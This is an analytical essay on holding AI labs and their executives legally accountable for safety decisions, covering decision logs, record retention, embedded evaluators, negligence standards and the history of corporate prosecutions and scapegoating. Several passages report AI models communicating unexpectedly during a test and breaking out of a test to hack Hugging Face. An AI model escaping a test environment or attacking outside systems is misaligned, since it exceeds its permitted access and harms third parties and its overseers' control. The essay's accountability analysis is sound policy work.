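A lab could shorten most of these disputes by logging its important safety decisions. For each release, restart or exception, an entry would name the person who decided and record what they had been told, who objected, and what else they had considered. An invented entry for 27 June at OpenAI might read: "The on-call engineer found agents communicating during a test, recommended letting it run, and told the head of security, who agreed at 4.10 p.m." A real entry would have taken two minutes to write, and it would have shown who received the advice that day and who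 made the decision.

The log should include incidents that caused no harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that investigators in aviation and healthcare learn a great deal from reports of near misses as well as accidents. The sighting in May was a near miss, and nobody outside OpenAI heard about it for three months.

People will write with the log in mind. A manager who wants a quick release can record that she "considered the risks" and have the real conversation by phone. It is harder to distort what computers record automatically, such as who received an alert, who opened a test report, and whose account switched a filter off. OpenAI is about to have many more of these automatic records. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous, and such a system can easily record who knew what and when. For the most severe alerts,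 the people paged should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

However, it would record this mostly about on-call engineers. After the next incident, an investigator could have a minute-by-minute account of what a junior engineer did but no record of the meeting in which executives decided how many engineers should be on call. To show who decided, a log has to cover those meetings too. Such a log would also make it harder for a lab to blame an unnamed employee, as xAI has done, without saying who had approved the work.

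These records are no help if the lab deletes them. In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant messages once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses them after that, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side. But unless the company meant to deprive its opponent of the messages, the judge can't tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. A lab that automatically deletes chat messages after 30 days, long before anything goes wrong, will usually have broken neither rule. Sutskever sent his memo to the directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

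Financial firms have less freedom over which records they keep. American brokers must keep their business messages for at least three years, and since 2021 regulators have fined firms more than $2 billion because staff used WhatsApp and other private channels that the firms did not archive. The rule would be quite easy to apply to AI labs, since it requires no agreement about what counts as safe. The fines also show that people readily move their conversations to unarchived channels, even in an industry that has had such rules for decades.

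Subpoenas work much better on companies than on people. A company cannot refuse to produce its records on the ground that they might incriminate it, and an employee who holds them for it generally has to hand them over. Any individual, however, can refuse to testify against themselves. Prosecutors sometimes overcome that refusal by granting immunity, as they did for the mining executive who testified against Don Blankenship.

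The most valuable accounts may also be the hardest to get. OpenAI says outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist them, were key partners in its response to the Hugging Face incident. If lawyers interviewed the on-call staff in July, while memories were fresh, the interviews are probably confidential. Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A prosecutor can therefore still ask the employees the same questions. Because the privilege belongs to the company, OpenAI could keep every interview secret, or it could waive the privilege and hand over one in which an engineer admits a mistake, even if the engineer objected.

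### Assessors inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026 two labs gave outside evaluators more permanent access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

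An assessor who is at the lab when a decision is made has a large advantage over one who arrives three weeks after the damage. If METR's staff had been at OpenAI in late May with access to the security team's messages, they might have read about the first sighting and asked who else knew. They would also have been useful witnesses, because they would have had less reason than an employee to protect a manager.

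Assessors have weaker powers than bank examiners, though. An examiner has a legal right to a bank's records, and obstructing one is a federal crime, while an assessor's access depends on a contract with the lab. At OpenAI the contract sets the scope, and an assessor whose task is to study a model's behaviour may be no more entitled to ask about a manager's decision than METR was in July. A legislature could fix this by giving assessors a right to see records of who approved each release, and to keep copies outside the lab.

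### Three dismissals and who will testify

Much of the evidence about who decided will have to come from employees, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may affect how willing employees are to give it. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open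 disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. A lab has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and a researcher can be sincere about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But the effect on witnesses is much the same either way. METR's investigation relied on researchers who were willing to talk, and an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR may now ask a lawyer before answering its questions.

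The three may be freer to speak now that they have left, although they probably still owe OpenAI confidentiality. A defence lawyer would also tell any jury that they bore a grudge. Nobody has said publicly whether they know who made the decisions in May, June and July. If they do, a subpoena would help both them and the investigator, because a confidentiality agreement does not usually excuse a witness from answering one.

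California's whistleblower protection would be of limited use in a dispute like this. It covers employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a danger or a breach of the frontier AI law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the lab with the power to act on it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Labs did not have evaluators working in their offices when the legislature wrote the protection, but the legislature could now extend it to reports made to them.

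## Whether "reasonable" can be judged while safety practice is unsettled

Even with a full record of who cut the tests, a court would have to decide whether cutting them was unreasonable. Critics of the reasonable-steps standard say nobody can answer that while experts disagree about which tests to run, how long to run them and which safeguards are enough. They argue that a judge would be inventing the standard afterwards, so the executive could not have known it in advance. Defenders reply that courts have ruled on new technology since the age of steam, often long before engineers agreed on best practice.

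Van der Merwe and colleagues side mostly with the defenders. They point out that American negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whatever technology they use. But they accept that courts have decided few if any cases about developers of general-purpose models, and that nobody knows how judges will define the duty. Most claims settle before judgment, so it could take many years to find out. Courts can reach a verdict, but a head of product deciding in May may not have been able to predict it.

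### What a court would consult

A court would probably start with the lab's own published framework. People who knew the models wrote it before anything went wrong, so hindsight did not affect it. In an ordinary negligence case, though, American courts generally treat a firm's internal rules only as evidence of what reasonable care required, not as the legal standard, partly because doing otherwise would punish firms for setting stricter rules than the law requires. California's frontier AI law avoids this problem by making it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework.

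Industry custom also counts, but more against a defendant than for one. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat a failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is not a complete defence. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed forecasts that would probably have sent them into harbour. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

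*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. If reasonable practice matters more than common practice, a judge could hold a lab to a sound voluntary standard that its rivals ignored.

That is right, but the radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap and fairly reliable, and everyone agreed what a weather forecast was for. The case helps most against a lab that leaves out a test it could easily have run, and much less against one that failed to invent a test. In the hospital case, the evaluation team had already designed the long exercises, so they were certainly "available". Custom is also harder to establish in AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they keep much of their practice secret.

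English medical law lets courts judge whether a doctor was negligent without choosing between experts who disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive treatment because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. Forty years later, the House of Lords added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

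Under a rule like this, the head of product would have a defence if respected evaluators had told him that the long exercises added little. But he consulted nobody else, and the one expert who wrote to him explained what the short test would miss. The rule would be easier to abuse in AI than in medicine. A hospital can't employ most of the country's doctors, but many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the labs or depend on them for access, so a lab might find its "responsible body of opinion" among its own staff.

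Regulators' guidance could help correct for that. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers of the most capable models can meet their testing duties, but signing it is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary, and it is too general for judging whether one week of intrusion testing is enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

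### Two weeks of testing against the expected harm

Judge Hand also proposed a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about another barge. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

A precaution seldom removes the whole risk, so a court should count only the loss it would prevent. Suppose delaying the launch by two weeks would have cost the lab $50 million, and a serious attack using the model would do $1 billion of damage, including the value of lives lost. Suppose also that the long exercises, and the stronger safeguards that would follow a bad result, would prevent half of such attacks. The expected benefit of the delay is P × $500 million, where P is the probability of a serious attack without it.

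| Chance of a serious attack without the full tests | Value of the two weeks | Skipping them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | Reasonable |
| 10% | $50 million | Borderline |
| 20% | $100 million | Negligent |

Honest experts could easily differ by this much, and rarer disasters make the judgment harder. Suppose there is also a chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and the tests would again prevent half of such attacks. If that chance is one in 1,000, the tests are worth another $50 million, which justifies the delay by itself. If it is one in 10,000, they are worth only another $5 million.

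Nobody can measure the difference. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below one in 1,000, a lab would need about 3,000 releases without such an attack, all with similar risk. Labs release far fewer models than that, and each new generation can do things the previous one couldn't.

Even the $50 million is debatable. Some customers would have waited two weeks, and others would have bought a rival's model, so society would have lost much less than the lab. If a court counted only $10 million, the break-even chance of a serious attack would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

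So the critics are right that this formula can't settle whether two weeks of testing were worth the delay. Their argument is weaker if they conclude that the harm was unforeseeable, since people can foresee a danger without knowing how likely it is. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described an imaginary case in which a model writes a computer worm during a lab's own tests and the worm escapes. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

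The formula also works well for precautions that impose little burden. The head of product could have spent ten minutes asking what the long exercises were for. The lab could have let a few hundred vetted customers use the model while testing continued. These steps are worth taking at almost any probability of harm that an expert would defend, and a manager's personal duty consists largely of such steps. British regulators fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for relying on a letter he had not checked, without having to decide how much testing a new banking platform needs.

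### Broken promises and low standards

People arguing about what is "reasonable" often mix up two complaints that need very different evidence. One is that a lab broke its own written rule. If its framework promised three weeks of intrusion tests and it ran one, a court only has to compare the two numbers. The lab may have had a good reason, such as an outside team that had already run the long exercises, but it should then be able to produce that team's results. Executives would have little basis to claim unfair surprise, because their own company wrote the rule.

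The other complaint is that a lab did less than an ideal lab would have done. Suppose the framework had always promised one week, and the lab ran exactly one week. The patients' families would have to show that a competent lab would have promised more. They would need evidence of industry custom, expert testimony and estimates of probability, and the other side would dispute all of it. A court could be confident only in extreme cases, such as a lab selling a model for professional programming without ever testing whether it could hack.

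Plans and advice fall in between. The lab may not have published the evaluation team's three-week plan, but the plan was its own judgement of what the model needed, made before the launch date became a problem. Anyone who departed from it should be able to give a reason other than the date. Advice from a single employee carries less weight, because cautious specialists can always think of another test. A manager can reasonably refuse some of their requests, but should understand each one first.

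For these reasons, a legislature that wanted to punish individuals could start with broken promises and unexplained departures from plans. Regulators and civil suits against the firm could address claims that the lab's whole standard was too low.

### Whether labs respond by promising less

A rule that punishes broken promises gives labs a reason to make fewer promises, or to make vague ones that are hard to break, such as a promise of "appropriate" testing.

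Labs revised their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, and several of the changes weakened them. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released the first model held to that standard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It replaced this with a more conditional commitment and a promise to publish regular risk reports.

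Competition explains the changes of spring 2025 better than fear of liability does. OpenAI's clause about rivals supports this, and California's governor did not sign the law that makes frameworks enforceable until that September. The law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic's change in February 2026 could have been a response to it, but the company gave a different reason, that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, had expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown.

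The four revisions show that labs will weaken a promise when it becomes hard to keep, even without a legal penalty for breaking it. They can't show how labs will behave once regulators start imposing fines, but a legislature that relies on labs' own promises still needs to set a minimum for them. It could also require a lab to wait, say, 60 days before a weaker rule applied to any model. The lab could still correct a rule that had turned out to be pointless, but it couldn't easily weaken one to meet a launch date.

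If every lab had a clause about rivals like OpenAI's, a single careless company could lower the customary standard of safety across the industry. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still refuse to accept that custom as an excuse.

### Standards due by 31 January 2027

Some common standards may emerge from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

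The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Each commitment could help a court judge what was reasonable.

| Deadline | Commitment | Possible use in a later case |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Identifies whose warnings executives should have heeded |
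| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Provides an opinion from outside the lab |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Gives dated promises to check |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Lets a court compare six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check compliance | Helps show what directors knew |

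The minimum standards matter most here because, if all six companies required long intrusion exercises before a release, an executive who skipped them could no longer say that the field had no settled practice. But each company sets its own internal standards, and the commitments don't require those standards to be strict or to match. The last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

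Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Still, if Kierans and colleagues are right about voluntary standards, a claimant could use the accord as evidence of what careful companies thought necessary.

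Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had already rejected this approach. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked Congress to require independent audits and to let the government set binding safety standards. It argued that outsiders cannot tell whether companies follow best practice or their own commitments. Government standards would also address the worry about labs promising less. Officials writing the rules would face the same disagreement among experts, but they would have to resolve it before a release rather than after a disaster.

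### The Senate's duty of care

Senators have discussed a federal rule that would depend heavily on the word "reasonable". On 11 September 2026, Reuters reported that negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it thought unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

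Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable.

The power to question labs before a release could give "reasonable" some content, though critics might say that unsettled practice proves the word is empty. If the secretary asked every large lab how it tested for hacking ability, the answers would quickly show what competent labs do. An official who rejected a plan would also have to explain why, and other labs could learn from the reasons if the government published them. Because the duty would fall on companies, Congress would have to add a separate one to cover executives.

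The talks could also lead to a less clear standard. Part of the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those laws included California's, Congress could replace a duty to keep specific promises with a general duty that nobody had yet defined.

None of this is close to becoming law. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two later Democratic proposals, a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers and a Senate framework for catastrophic risks.

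### Writing down the reasons

Kierans and colleagues would address the problem through documentation. Among other changes, they want NIST to add templates to its framework for recording how a company weighed risks against other goals and why it decided as it did. They suggest that a federal body could certify companies that follow these practices. They also think AI labs could be persuaded to accept strict documentation by a liability cap modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators.

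Written reasons would help a court even where nobody agrees on the right amount of testing. A judge who can't say whether three weeks of testing were necessary can still see that the only reason on file for stopping at one week was the launch date. But people may also write these documents only as a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance had coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

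They also draw on aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires manufacturers to document software throughout its life. This standard carries over less well to AI. Aircraft engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test whether it meets that requirement, but nobody writes a language model's abilities into a specification. A lab can therefore document its decisions about a model far more completely than the model itself, though the decisions matter more for judging executives.

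A liability cap seems a lot to give a lab in exchange for these records, because it would weaken the lab's incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which damages already do too little to deter. Congress could instead require labs to hand over the documents, as regulators require banks to do.

### Facts that would settle the disagreement

Much of this dispute is about facts that someone could collect. Labs that run both short and long exercises could publish how often the long ones reveal a dangerous ability that the short ones missed. If that happened with 9 of 60 models, an executive who skipped the long exercises would have taken roughly a 15 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. The figure would replace one of the guesses in Judge Hand's formula with a measurement, though it would not show how likely anyone was to use the ability in an attack.

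The minimum standards due in January will provide more evidence if the companies publish them or a court obtains them. If the six documents are similar, that would favour the defenders. If one company requires two days of intrusion testing and another requires six weeks, the critics will have a good point, at least about how long to test.

Researchers could also test whether experts agree. They could give 30 experienced evaluators from many employers the records of ten past releases, without revealing what happened afterwards, and ask which releases fell below competent practice. If 25 or more gave the same answer for most of the releases, "reasonable" would be clear enough for a court to use, even if the evaluators could not write it down as a rule. If they split evenly on a release, nobody should go to prison for it, and no executive should lose a career over it.

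## Whether liability has reached the people who decided

Even when experts agree that a release fell below competent practice, a court may punish someone other than the person who chose to fall short. Critics of individual liability expect courts to punish the junior staff who carry out decisions and spare the executives who set the dates and budgets. A scapegoat here means someone who bears more blame or punishment than their part in the decision warrants, so a scapegoat can still be at fault. Prosecutions in other industries give some idea of how well founded the critics' fear is.

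### Charges after 306 corporate settlements

American prosecutors often settle with a large company instead of putting it on trial. The company admits what it did, pays a penalty and promises to reform, and prosecutors shelve the charges or never bring them. A company is normally guilty of a federal crime only if someone who works for it committed one, so each settlement should involve at least one guilty person. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, the law professor Brandon Garrett (2015) found that prosecutors charged officers or employees at only 104, or 34 per cent, of the 306 companies that made such settlements between 2001 and 2014.

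Prosecutors charged 414 people at those 104 companies, most of them middle managers. Those charged included 26 chief executives, 13 presidents, 28 chief financial officers and 59 vice-presidents, or about 30 per cent of the total if nobody held two of these posts.

The 26 chief executives are better compared with the number of settlements than with all 414 people charged, because a company has only one chief executive and may have hundreds of middle managers. Even if all 26 came from different companies, prosecutors charged a chief executive after fewer than 9 per cent of the settlements. That doesn't show how often the person who decided avoided being charged, because Garrett recorded people's job titles, not who made the decisions. For example, a regional sales manager who arranged a bribe without telling anyone would count as a middle manager despite having made the decision.

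Of the 414 people charged, 266 pleaded guilty and courts convicted another 42 at trial. Judges or prosecutors dropped the charges against 52 people before trial, 11 won acquittals, and appeals courts overturned nine convictions. About 40 cases were still open, some because the accused were fugitives or abroad. Garrett estimates that 15 per cent of the prosecutions failed, far above the usual rate for federal white-collar cases. Only 128 people, fewer than a third of those charged, went to jail, and their sentences averaged 40 months.

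More recent figures from banking are worse for prosecutors. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Buell, 2024) followed the cases from three scandals: the mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash, the rigging of the Libor interest rate, and collusion over a currency benchmark. American and British prosecutors brought 58 criminal cases against individuals. Only 19 ended in convictions that survived appeal, and 13 people went to prison. Across all US federal cases, juries and judges acquit fewer than 1 per cent of defendants.

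Buell concluded that civil cases were not easy for the government either, even though it often had to show only negligence. Civil enforcers did better in the currency scandal, where American bank regulators brought nine actions against individuals and obtained seven industry bans and two fines. British regulators had only one successful action in nearly five years of the senior managers regime.

These figures are only a loose guide to AI labs. Buell's cases are all financial, Garrett's cover many kinds of crime, and we can learn little from either set about skipped safety tests. Because a lab has few major releases, it should also be easier to connect its leaders to a particular decision than to connect a bank's leaders to a particular trade.

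### Four disasters and the people prosecutors charged

Safety failures are a closer comparison, but nobody seems to have counted the prosecutions that follow them. In four well-known cases, prosecutors charged operational or middle-ranking staff.

| Disaster | People charged | Main charge | Result | People above them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon explosion, 2010 (11 dead) | Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP's senior staff at the well | Manslaughter and water pollution | No manslaughter trial; acquittal for Kaluza, ten months' probation for Vidrine | No charges for causing the explosion |
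| Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, 2013 (47 dead) | Thomas Harding, train driver; Richard Labrie, traffic controller; Jean Demaître, operations manager | Criminal negligence causing death | Acquittals for all three | Fines for breaking a safety rule |
| Uber test-car crash, 2018 (1 dead) | Rafaela Vasquez, safety driver | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' probation | No charges |
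| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 (346 dead) | Mark Forkner, lead technical pilot | Wire fraud | Acquittal | No criminal charges; $1 million civil settlement by the chief executive |

Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which meant changing its flight-control system. The company wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Forkner, who dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration about training, had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". This must have seemed like strong evidence to the prosecution, but the jury acquitted him in less than two hours, probably because he was not an engineer and may not have understood how much the system had changed.

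His lawyer called him a scapegoat. Buell thinks that may be partly true, but doubts that a more determined prosecutor could have convicted anyone else at Boeing. The prosecutor would have had to prove that an executive understood the engineering problem, saw what it implied for training, and took part in what Boeing told the regulator. The civil settlement with the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, concerned his public statements after the first crash, not the design of the aircraft.

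In its account of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government blamed staff on the drilling rig for not raising the alarm in time for people onshore to step in. One of the charges against Kaluza and Vidrine was an old maritime form of manslaughter that requires only negligence. A judge dismissed it because the statute covers people who navigate a vessel, not people who drill from one, and prosecutors later dropped the other manslaughter charges. BP's head of exploration for the Gulf of Mexico was tried, but for allegedly misleading the government about the size of the spill, and a jury acquitted him.

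Buell argues that choosing a generally riskier strategy does not make an executive criminally liable for what happens on one rig on one day, even though many people thought the real fault lay with the managers who had pushed BP into deeper and riskier wells. A lab's chief executive who halved the safety budget would have the same defence if an overworked engineer later missed a warning.

The Lac-Mégantic prosecutions reached more senior people, but by a different legal route. In July 2013 Harding left a train carrying crude oil on a slope overnight with too few handbrakes on. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the Quebec town and exploded. Canada's transport safety investigators listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including the railway's weak safety culture. After the jury acquitted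 the three employees of criminal negligence, the railway's former chief executive and four other managers, including Demaître, pleaded guilty to breaking a rule about securing trains. Each paid a C$50,000 fine. Harding pleaded guilty to the same kind of offence and received a six-month sentence to serve in the community.

So prosecutors succeeded against the chief executive only when they charged a safety-rule violation instead of responsibility for the deaths, and the penalty was light. Even then, the train driver received the heaviest sentence. A rule against skipping promised tests might work similarly at a lab.

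These cases can't show how often liability reaches the people who decided. They are famous partly because the accused were junior, and other famous cases would give the opposite impression. Prosecutors convicted the mining executive Don Blankenship, for example, and charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive of Volkswagen, over software that hid illegal emissions from its diesel cars. Winterkorn stayed in Germany, out of reach of the American courts, which sent two less senior employees to prison. Buell regards the Volkswagen case as extraordinary because top executives expressly agreed to break the law and left a record of it.

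### Why cases stop below the top

Prosecutors usually start with the people who carried out the act, because their conduct and knowledge are easiest to prove. Forkner sent his emails under his own name. In the currency scandal, traders at rival banks discussed their positions in recorded chats and called themselves a cartel. Senior managers more often set a target and leave others to work out how to meet it. A manager can want a launch on 1 June without wanting anyone to cut a test. In the hospital case, all the chief executive did was set a date in March and say nothing in May.

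Prosecuting junior employees first would matter less if it led to cases against their bosses. Prosecutors have traditionally worked their way up criminal organisations this way, because convicted employees often testify against their bosses in return for a lighter sentence. But Buell finds that in corporate cases, jurors and judges often accept that a junior defendant was only doing the job or was taking the blame for the company. Three of the currency traders went on trial together in New York in 2018. The prosecution's main witness, who had taken part in the chats himself, said on cross-examination that he hadn't thought at the time that he was doing anything wrong. The jury acquitted all three in less than a day. With each acquittal of that kind, prosecutors also lose a possible witness against someone more senior.

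Scapegoating can therefore protect the people at the top even when it fails in court. A jury acquitted Forkner more than three years after the first crash, and by then no case against anyone above him had got any stronger.

### When the firm names the culprit

Prosecutors usually learn what happened inside a large company from the company itself. It hires the lawyers who interview the staff, and its leaders decide what those lawyers investigate and what to give prosecutors.

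In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the power steering and stopped the airbags from working. More than 120 people died. The company shared its outside lawyers' findings with the government and published them. The lawyers described a habit that staff called "the GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and then nobody did it. The inquiry found one arguably culpable employee, a lower-level engineer. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and the company paid $900 million.

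There is no evidence that those lawyers protected anyone. But a lab's board might be less scrupulous, and would have good reason to find that the fault lay two or three levels down. This can lead to what the legal scholar William Laufer called "reverse whistleblowing," in which a firm's leaders identify guilty subordinates and offer evidence against them in the hope of leniency for the firm.

American policy has for years rewarded companies for identifying the individuals responsible for misconduct. *The Corporation as Snitch* reports that in September 2015 the Justice Department announced that a company would get no credit for cooperating unless it identified "all individuals involved in or responsible for the misconduct". The department relaxed the rule in 2018 and restored it in 2021. Temple Law School's *Are Corporations the New Whistleblowers?* (2026) describes companies as increasingly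 active informants against individuals.

The word "all" should protect junior staff, because a company that hands over one engineer and keeps quiet about a director risks losing its credit. This protection works only if prosecutors can tell that someone has been left out. Garrett worries that senior people who control the negotiations may avoid blame while lower-ranking employees get "thrown under the bus". He doesn't measure how often this happens, which would be hard because a report that successfully hid a senior person's role would look the same as an honest one.

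Boeing's settlement shows why outsiders get suspicious. In January 2021 the company admitted conspiring to defraud its regulator. The agreement blamed two technical pilots and said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Forkner, nine months later. The statement about senior management may well be accurate, but no executive had to defend it before a jury.

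In the hospital case, the lab could give investigators the warning from the head of evaluations and the head of product's order to go ahead with one week. Both are genuine, but together they make the shortcut look like the work of one impatient manager. To learn the rest, investigators would have to ask who set the date, what bonus depended on it, and why the chief executive never replied.

### The moral crumple zone

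Automated systems add another way for blame to shift down the hierarchy. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of such a system to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The operator has limited control over the system but takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and ran it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level, so the operators inferred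 it from another tank, which was full. Managers had also tolerated the clogging problem that started the accident for weeks, because fixing it meant shutting the reactor down.

Elish opens with the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, but was writing before anyone had been charged. In March 2018, Vasquez was at the wheel of a self-driving test car when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark. A television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone. Prosecutors said she was watching it, while her lawyers said she was only listening and had been looking at a work device. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does nearly all the work.

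Some of Uber's choices look like safety shortcuts. The previous autumn, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking so that the braking would not conflict with Uber's own software. That software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Days before the crash, an operations manager had emailed senior colleagues to warn that the test cars kept having accidents and that some drivers lacked proper training. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company.

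The AI lab job closest to Vasquez's is probably that of the on-call engineer who is woken by an automated monitor at three in the morning. She has the formal power to stop a model's work, but she may have only half an hour to judge an unfamiliar alarm. She may also expect her manager to object if she halts an expensive run for nothing. If she lets the model continue and it does damage, people will say that a human was in control.

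### Experiments with powerless deputies

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports an experiment by economists on whether people blame the person who takes the last step. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, made up of a decider, a deputy and two recipients. The decider could split 20 points equally, choose a split that gave the decider and the deputy nine points each and the recipients one each, or hand the choice to the deputy. A recipient could then give up one point to destroy up to seven points of the other players' earnings.

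Deciders passed the choice on 17 per cent of the time when they knew that nobody could punish them, and 56 per cent of the time when recipients could. This made sense because recipients directed most of their punishment at whoever had made the final choice. Recipients kept punishing in this way when people played ten rounds with changing partners, and deciders passed the choice on more often in the later rounds.

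The deputies in Zurich could have chosen the equal split, so it was fair to blame them for not doing so. An engineer carrying out an order has less choice. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman therefore ran a version in Santa Barbara in which the deputy had no fair option. If the decider passed the choice on, the deputy could only pick which recipient got $2 and which got nothing. In another version, the deputy could only press a button that made a computer pick at random.

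| What the deputy could do | Who made the unequal split | Average taken from the decider | Average taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a fair or an unequal split | Decider | 4.27 points | 0.75 points |
| | Deputy | 1.31 points | 3.96 points |
| Choose only which recipient lost more | Decider | $2.58 | $0.95 |
| | Deputy | $1.92 | $1.72 |
| Start a random draw | Decider | $2.17 | $1.06 |
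| | Random draw | $1.64 | $1.20 |

Recipients did punish powerless deputies. The deputy who could choose only between two unfair splits lost about 80 per cent more than when the decider had made the choice directly. The total that recipients took from the two players barely changed, at $3.53 and $3.64, which suggests that they shifted punishment between the players instead of adding to it. The decider still lost slightly more than the deputy. When the deputy only started a random draw, the rise in the deputy's losses was small enough to be due to chance, although only 32 people were choosing punishments in that version.

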